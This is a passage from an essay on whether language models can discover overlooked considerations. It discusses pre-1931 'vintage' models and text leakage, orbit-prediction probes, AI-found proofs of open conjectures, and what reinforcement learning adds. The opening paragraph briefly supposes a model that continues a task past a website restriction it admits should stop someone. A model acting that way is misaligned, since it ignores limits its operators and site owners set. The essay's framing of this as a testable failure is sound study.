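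The website cases would need a similar test. Researchers could give the model the same task with and without the restriction, and separately ask it whether someone who encountered that restriction should continue. If it answered that they should stop but continued when doing the task itself, the problem would be motivation, or a failure to apply what it knew while working. If it answered that they had no reason to stop, it would have failed to recognize that the restriction mattered.

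## Attempts to find what no source had written

In almost all the tests described so far, whoever wrote the question already knew which fact was decisive. That makes it hard to test whether a model can find a consideration that no source recorded, because the model may have read whatever the researchers have read. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before a discovery, or by giving it a problem that nobody has solved.

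### Models whose reading stops at a given year

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It calls such models "vintage", a term it credits to Owain Evans. One use would be to test whether a model can arrive at ideas from after its training data, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. It also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

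A more modest test would use the danger that an MRI scanner poses to people with steel splinters in their eyes. By 1930, eye surgeons had been removing such splinters with large electromagnets for decades, but nobody had written about MRI scanners, which did not yet exist. Researchers could describe a machine that slides a patient into a very strong magnet and ask talkie who should stay out of it. If talkie named people who grind metal, it would have found a danger that no source in its training text had connected with such a machine.

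The results Levine and colleagues report come from easier tests. They measured surprise as talkie's prediction loss relative to text length on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Researchers also asked vintage models, which are trained only on text from before 1931, to write computer programs, something that text could not have taught them. With a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem, the models produced some correct programs, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by copying this one and changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which was the only change needed.

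Vintage models are still weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 27.9 percent on a set of difficult school science questions, most of which offer four answers. The larger talkie scored 35.6 percent, and a modern model little more than half TypewriterLM's size scored 51.6 percent. Poor scans are part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that training on old texts transcribed by conventional software was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to 70 percent. If a model does little better than guessing on school science, we learn almost nothing about what prediction can do from its failure to discover general relativity.

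A success would also need careful interpretation. Someone who asks a model for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity has already told it which two subjects to connect. The training cutoff matters too. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used it to argue that gravity bends light. A model trained on text up to 1911 would therefore start with one of the decisive considerations, provided that text included German journals.

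If a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of proposing the right idea on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 attempts is about 86 percent. Researchers who already know the answer can then pick it out from the wrong ones, but in that case the judgment of relevance is largely theirs.

### Later text that leaks in

A vintage model's success is less convincing if its training text includes anything written after the cutoff date. Talkie's text was supposed to end in 1930, but the model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in because old books often come with modern introductions and footnotes, and because archives sometimes record the wrong date. Newer software for reading scanned pages makes fewer mistakes than older software, but Levine and colleagues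 found that it tends to insert modern facts that are not on the page.

Even a very good filter lets through a lot of modern text at this scale. If one token in 100,000 came from after the cutoff, talkie would have been trained on 2.6 million modern tokens, the equivalent of 26 books of 100,000 tokens each. A single page of a physics textbook could ruin the test with general relativity.

Further training can introduce more modern influence. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues had a modern Claude model score its answers, and after this training an earlier version answered in lists like those on websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They limited its training answers to words from a historical source document and a short list of common function words. Claude wrote some of the accompanying instructions, which people then checked for modern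 knowledge.

To test the cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 were to each model. Surprise rose after the cutoff for the vintage models but stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model. This is good evidence that most later history is missing from the vintage models' training text, but it can't rule out a single leaked footnote about the discovery a model is being tested on.

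The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a project aimed more directly at discovery. The standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, so this version starts from a base model that wasn't and continues training on physics texts from before 1900. It is an intermediate step towards reinforcement learning for discovery. Modern knowledge could also leak in during reinforcement learning if the person who designs the scoring knows modern physics, because the scores may steer the model towards the ideas worth pursuing.

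Telling a modern model to forget everything after a given date would be much easier than training a vintage model, but it doesn't work reliably. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models recalled economic data even when their instructions set a historical boundary. Vintage models have not yet given good evidence for or against the third sense of exceeding, because of leaks and because the models are weak.

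### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

A model could also predict everything that a discovery explains without making the discovery. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined this possibility by training a transformer to predict the orbits of planets. They wanted to know whether it would learn Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law is also a judgment of relevance. Of all the things one could record about a star and a planet, it says that only their masses and the distance between them affect the force.

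A predictor can often do without these quantities. Suppose a planet circles its star at a constant speed, and an astronomer records its position relative to the star at equal intervals. If the planet moves through an angle θ each time, then

next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position.

When θ is 60 degrees, 2 cos θ is 1, so a planet that was at (1, 0) and is now at (0.5, 0.87) will next be at (−0.5, 0.87). Anyone who has seen three positions can work out 2 cos θ and predict the orbit indefinitely without knowing anything about mass or force.

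The rule is no help when something changes. If the star had twice the mass, a planet at the same distance would have to move about 1.41 times as fast to keep a circular orbit. Newton's law gives that figure immediately, while someone with only the rule would have to wait for three new positions.

Since both methods predict a circular orbit perfectly, a prediction score on such orbits can't show which one a model uses. Elliptical orbits need a more complicated rule, but that rule need not involve mass or force either. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data. The probe gives a trained model a little information and tests how it extrapolates. For example, researchers could show the model the correct force on a few planets and ask for the force on others. Many formulas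 fit a few examples, but a model that has organised its knowledge around mass and distance should extrapolate from them according to Newton's law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the model as making highly accurate predictions but showing no sign of gravitational forces in its internal representations. The same was true of a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

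When Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to models of the board game Othello, the models tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal next. Boards that differ in important ways can still allow the same next moves. Shai and colleagues' small transformer, by contrast, kept separate track of beliefs that led to the same next prediction. Evidently, networks sometimes learn more than the next prediction requires, but not reliably.

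The same could happen with patients. If one clinic orders an eye X-ray for everyone and another never does, a model can predict the X-rays from the clinic's name. It would have a very low prediction loss without having to learn any connection between X-rays and steel.

The orbit model differs greatly from a language model. It had no books to read and could not run experiments. Johannes Kepler also described planetary orbits accurately without knowing Newton's law, which appeared most of a century later. *From Kepler to Newton* attributes what a transformer learns to its inductive biases, which designers can change. The experiment therefore shows that a model can predict well without finding the quantities that matter, but it doesn't show that a predictor can never find them. An ordinary language model names mass and distance easily because it learned from physics textbooks that had already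 identified them as relevant.

### The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Open mathematical problems are a cleaner test than old discoveries because no solution can have appeared in the training text. AI models solved many of them in 2026. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has an unusually good record of where its ideas came from.

When a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, the probability that it answers yes is given by a polynomial, a formula built from sums and products of the bits. The fewer times the computer reads the input, the lower the polynomial's degree. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies enough between inputs, at least one bit must be influential, meaning that flipping it changes the value noticeably on average. If they are right, an ordinary computer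 could find the answer on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and fixing it in the formula.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 always has a bit whose influence is at least (variance/d)⁷. Earlier bounds for the general case shrank exponentially as the degree grew. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) dates the conjecture to 2009 and recalls a failed 2019 attempt to prove it.

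David Turturean, of the company Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built software that let many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model work together. The instances searched the literature, proposed ideas, tested them and supervised one another. They produced the mathematical statements and wrote the first complete proof on the third day. The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

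The proof depends on certificates, which are close to a mathematical version of relevance. A certificate for an input is a set of its bits that determines the answer regardless of the other bits. A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight. If flipping a set of bits would change the answer, their weights must add up to at least 1. The size of a fractional certificate is the sum of its weights.

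The AND function of two bits gives 1 only if both bits are 1. On the input 11, flipping either bit changes the answer, so each bit needs a weight of 1 and the total weight is 2. On 00, the answer changes only if both bits flip, so a weight of 1/2 on each is enough and the total is 1. The total is also 1 on 01 and 10.

The central inequality says that the largest influence of any bit is at least

4 × (average of 1/cost, counting only inputs with answer 1) × (average of 1/cost, counting only inputs with answer 0),

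where both averages run over all inputs and the ones left out count as zero. Here that gives 4 × 1/8 × 3/4, or 3/8. The true figure is 1/2, since flipping a bit changes the answer exactly when the other bit is 1.

### Whether the key step was a known tool

According to Turturean's timeline, the model's instances brought in Reimer's butterfly lemma from the literature, along with a related inequality by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth, before proposing any of the main statements. They then set out to find a version for fractional certificates. The first main statement they proposed was the central inequality, and the argument from which it follows came later. They had therefore judged the two earlier results relevant before they had a proof to confirm it.

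Specialists had some reason to make the same connection. Turturean reports that Aaronson and Ambainis had already noted that their conjecture would imply a quantum counterpart of a theorem by Smyth. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain that Smyth had proved that theorem with the inequality the model brought in. The literature therefore already linked the conjecture to the inequality, but nobody had turned that link into a proof.

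Reimer's lemma, the known tool, guarantees a certain way of rearranging a set of inputs, but the proof needs a rearrangement that also respects a separate limit for each bit. To find one, the model combined all the possible rearrangements with plus and minus signs so that many cancelled out. Blanc and colleagues call this step "magical" and know of no simpler argument to replace it.

The model also had to depart from the best published plan. In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang connected the problem with fractional certificates and showed that another conjecture of theirs would settle it. That conjecture was false as stated. The model's proof keeps their general approach but replaces the conjecture with the new inequality. Blanc and colleagues say the new idea is its use of average costs rather than the highest ones.

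The key step thus combined a new idea with a known tool that nobody had worked out how to apply to this problem. This is good evidence for the third sense of exceeding, and better evidence than a comparison with recruited experts, because many of the people best placed to find the proof had worked on the problem for years. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), which gives a second proof, also uses published inequalities, including one from 2005, so the existing literature may have contained more than one way to the answer.

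### Other problems solved in 2026

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to depend more on a new idea. The conjecture says that certain systems of equations are extremely hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports the reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Moshkovitz describes the main innovation as a new code, a way of writing information redundantly so that one can test it for errors. Specialists would have expected one of two other codes, and Moshkovitz first called this one "some alien craziness".

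After studying the proof, Moshkovitz gave the construction a more familiar name, "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code and noise tests are both old ideas, so even this construction, once understood, looks partly like a combination of known ones. But no one had thought to combine them, and OpenAI's paper was so badly written that Moshkovitz needed AI help to read it.

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. An algorithm that uses random choices had achieved this speed in the 1990s.

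Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that the three researchers described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. Their account is unusually clear about where the ideas came from, but it doesn't settle whether they were old tools or new ones.

The 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 were the successes from attempts on about 4,000 problems. A success rate of around 9 percent, after about three hours of computing per problem, is remarkable for problems that whole communities had worked on for years. But the model usually failed to find a consideration that would have solved the problem, if one exists.

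### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from learning to predict text, because the proofs came from models with further training, often working inside software that let them search and try again. Much of that training is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program scores them, and the training favours those with higher scores. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a score of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

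A common version weights each solution by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If one of eight solutions is right, the average is 0.125, so the right one gets a weight of +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. If all eight are wrong, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from them.

A model that mentions the foundry once in 1,000 attempts will do so in about 0.8 percent of such groups, so thousands of groups will give the training some successes to reinforce. If the model never mentions the foundry, there is nothing to reward, however long the training continues.

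### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Yue and colleagues (2025) measured whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones easier to see. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), their main finding was that reinforcement learning often improved the score for a single attempt, but with many attempts the trained model solved no more problems than its base model, and sometimes fewer.

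An invented example shows how both can be true. A base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts but never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average chance of solving a problem | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer. But the base model could already solve A, and the trained model can no longer solve B. If most reinforcement learning works like this, models learn to produce the right considerations through prediction, and further training mainly makes them choose those considerations more often. This is consistent with Karan and Du's finding that sharpening a base model's probabilities roughly matched reinforcement learning.

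But counting a success in 500 attempts is too generous to the base model. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A high score may therefore reflect luck unless someone also checks the reasoning.

The objection is stronger for judging relevance. A model that mentions the foundry once in 1,000 answers, along with every other line in the patient's file, has not judged the foundry relevant. Someone still has to choose among the thousand answers, the task at which Dennett's robot R2D1 failed. If reinforcement learning raises the rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten, it has added most of what a radiographer would want from the model, even if the model could already have produced every sentence it now writes.

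*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if something helps it reach its first successes on problems it always fails. A curriculum can do this by ordering problems so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones. Suppose a proof needs two unusual ideas, and the model has each of them once in 1,000 attempts. It will have both about once in a million attempts, too rarely for training to reward. If easier problems first teach it to use one idea half the time, it will have both about once in 2,000 attempts.

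The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an older and more extreme case. According to a student report on Aaronson's blog, it became stronger than the original AlphaGo after three days of playing only against itself. It can't have learned which moves mattered from human games, because it was trained on none. Reinforcement learning in general is therefore not limited to what a predictor of human behaviour could already produce. But Go has far fewer possible moves at each turn than a proof has possible next steps, so random play soon wins some games, while random text almost never proves a theorem. A language model probably needs what it learned from prediction to produce any successes that reinforcement learning can build on.

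Researchers could test how much prediction contributed to the proofs of 2026 by running a base model in the same software as the model trained with reinforcement learning. Both would have the same access to the literature, the same proof checker and the same amount of computing. If the base model introduced Reimer's lemma and found how to strengthen it, prediction would account for most of the achievement. If it never did so in any feasible number of attempts, reinforcement learning would have supplied something essential.

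### A goal and a check

Mathematics gives a model a precise goal, which many new situations lack. Turturean's software began with a conjecture that people had already identified as important, and Aaronson and Ambainis had seen that a question about quantum computers could become a question about influential bits. The models chose many smaller goals along the way, but they did not have to decide what was worth proving.

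These attempts also depend on a reliable check. Little is lost when a model pursues a thousand irrelevant ideas if a proof checker rejects all of them and accepts the one that works. With a less reliable check, the same search can be useless. Suppose one of 1,000 proposals is right, and a reviewer always accepts the right one but also accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones. The reviewer will accept about eleven proposals, so each has only a 9 percent chance of being right. If the reviewer accepts 10 percent of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 1 percent.

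The hidden scores in TasteVal and the responses to each move in ARC-AGI-3 also show a model whether it has noticed the right thing. *SARL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning's dependence on automatic checks as a bottleneck outside such settings. Even where a check exists, such as an X-ray for steel in the eye, nobody will order it if the danger has never occurred to anyone.
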